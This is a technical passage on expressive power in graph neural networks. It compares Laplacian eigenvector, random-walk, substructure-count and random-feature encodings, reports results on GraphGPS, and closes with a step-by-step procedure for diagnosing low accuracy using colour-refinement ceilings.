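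**Positional encodings** from Laplacian eigenvectors are powerful but ambiguous. If x is an eigenvector, so is −x, and a repeated eigenvalue, such as the eigenvalue 1 of the 6-cycle, allows infinitely many equally valid choices of eigenvectors. The model's output can therefore depend on which ones the software happens to return. Random-walk encodings avoid this by recording the probability that a walk is back at its starting node after 1, 2, 3 or more steps. After three steps, this probability is 1/4 in a triangle and 0 in the 6-cycle. However, these encodings can't separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, because the parameters of a strongly regular graph determine all its return probabilities.

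An encoding that separates more graphs does not necessarily give better predictions. On ZINC, using one Laplacian eigenvector gave as low an error bound as using many, while lowering the bound with random-walk encodings took more steps. Yet Akbiyik and colleagues note that random-walk encodings did better in trained networks, perhaps because the eigenvectors add variation that the network overfits. They recommend choosing the type of encoding based on the domain, then using the smallest one that identifies enough nodes.

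Their own training runs support modest expectations. They added seven simple features to GraphGPS, a network that combines message passing with attention. On CIFAR10, a set of images turned into graphs, one of these features, closeness, reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for the best existing encoding. On PATTERN, a node-classification task, all seven did worse than the existing encoding. One round of colour refinement is already enough to allow 100% accuracy on CIFAR10, so that task did not need more distinguishing power.

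**Random node features** don't require choosing a pattern, but the network has to learn from data that the random values don't matter. If each graph in IMDB-MULTI keeps its random values throughout training, a network can fit contradictory labels on isomorphic copies by memorising those values. With fresh values at test time, the memorised values no longer help, and the expected accuracy on the dataset is no higher than the best possible without random features.

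| Route | Main gain | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| substructure counts | the chosen pattern, at any level | generality, and time if the patterns are large |
| Laplacian eigenvectors | position in the whole graph | a unique encoding |
| random-walk encodings | information about short cycles, without ambiguity | all power beyond folklore 2-WL |
| random node features | any function, in principle | equal outputs for isomorphic graphs, and probably some data efficiency |
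| network on pairs | a proven level without choosing patterns | time, and memory of order n² |

### A decision procedure

1. Remove isomorphic copies or keep them all in the same split. Count how many carry contradictory labels, since no network can fix those.
2. Run colour refinement with exactly the features and number of rounds that the network will have, including edge features, and compute the ceiling.
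3. If the ceiling is too low, add the missing features or rounds first. If it stays low, run folklore 2-WL on the graphs that still conflict. Move up a level only if that separates them.
4. If the ceiling is high but the training accuracy is low, work on width, depth and optimisation.
5. If the training accuracy is high but the test accuracy is low, ask which structure determines the label. Add a count of that structure, and check whether it moves graphs of different classes apart more than graphs of the same class.
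6. If no single pattern is a good candidate, try the local test on pairs before anything larger.
7. Compare the stronger network with message passing that has the same added features, data splits and tuning budget, over several random seeds. Keep the stronger network only if its gain exceeds the variation between seeds and justifies the extra training time.
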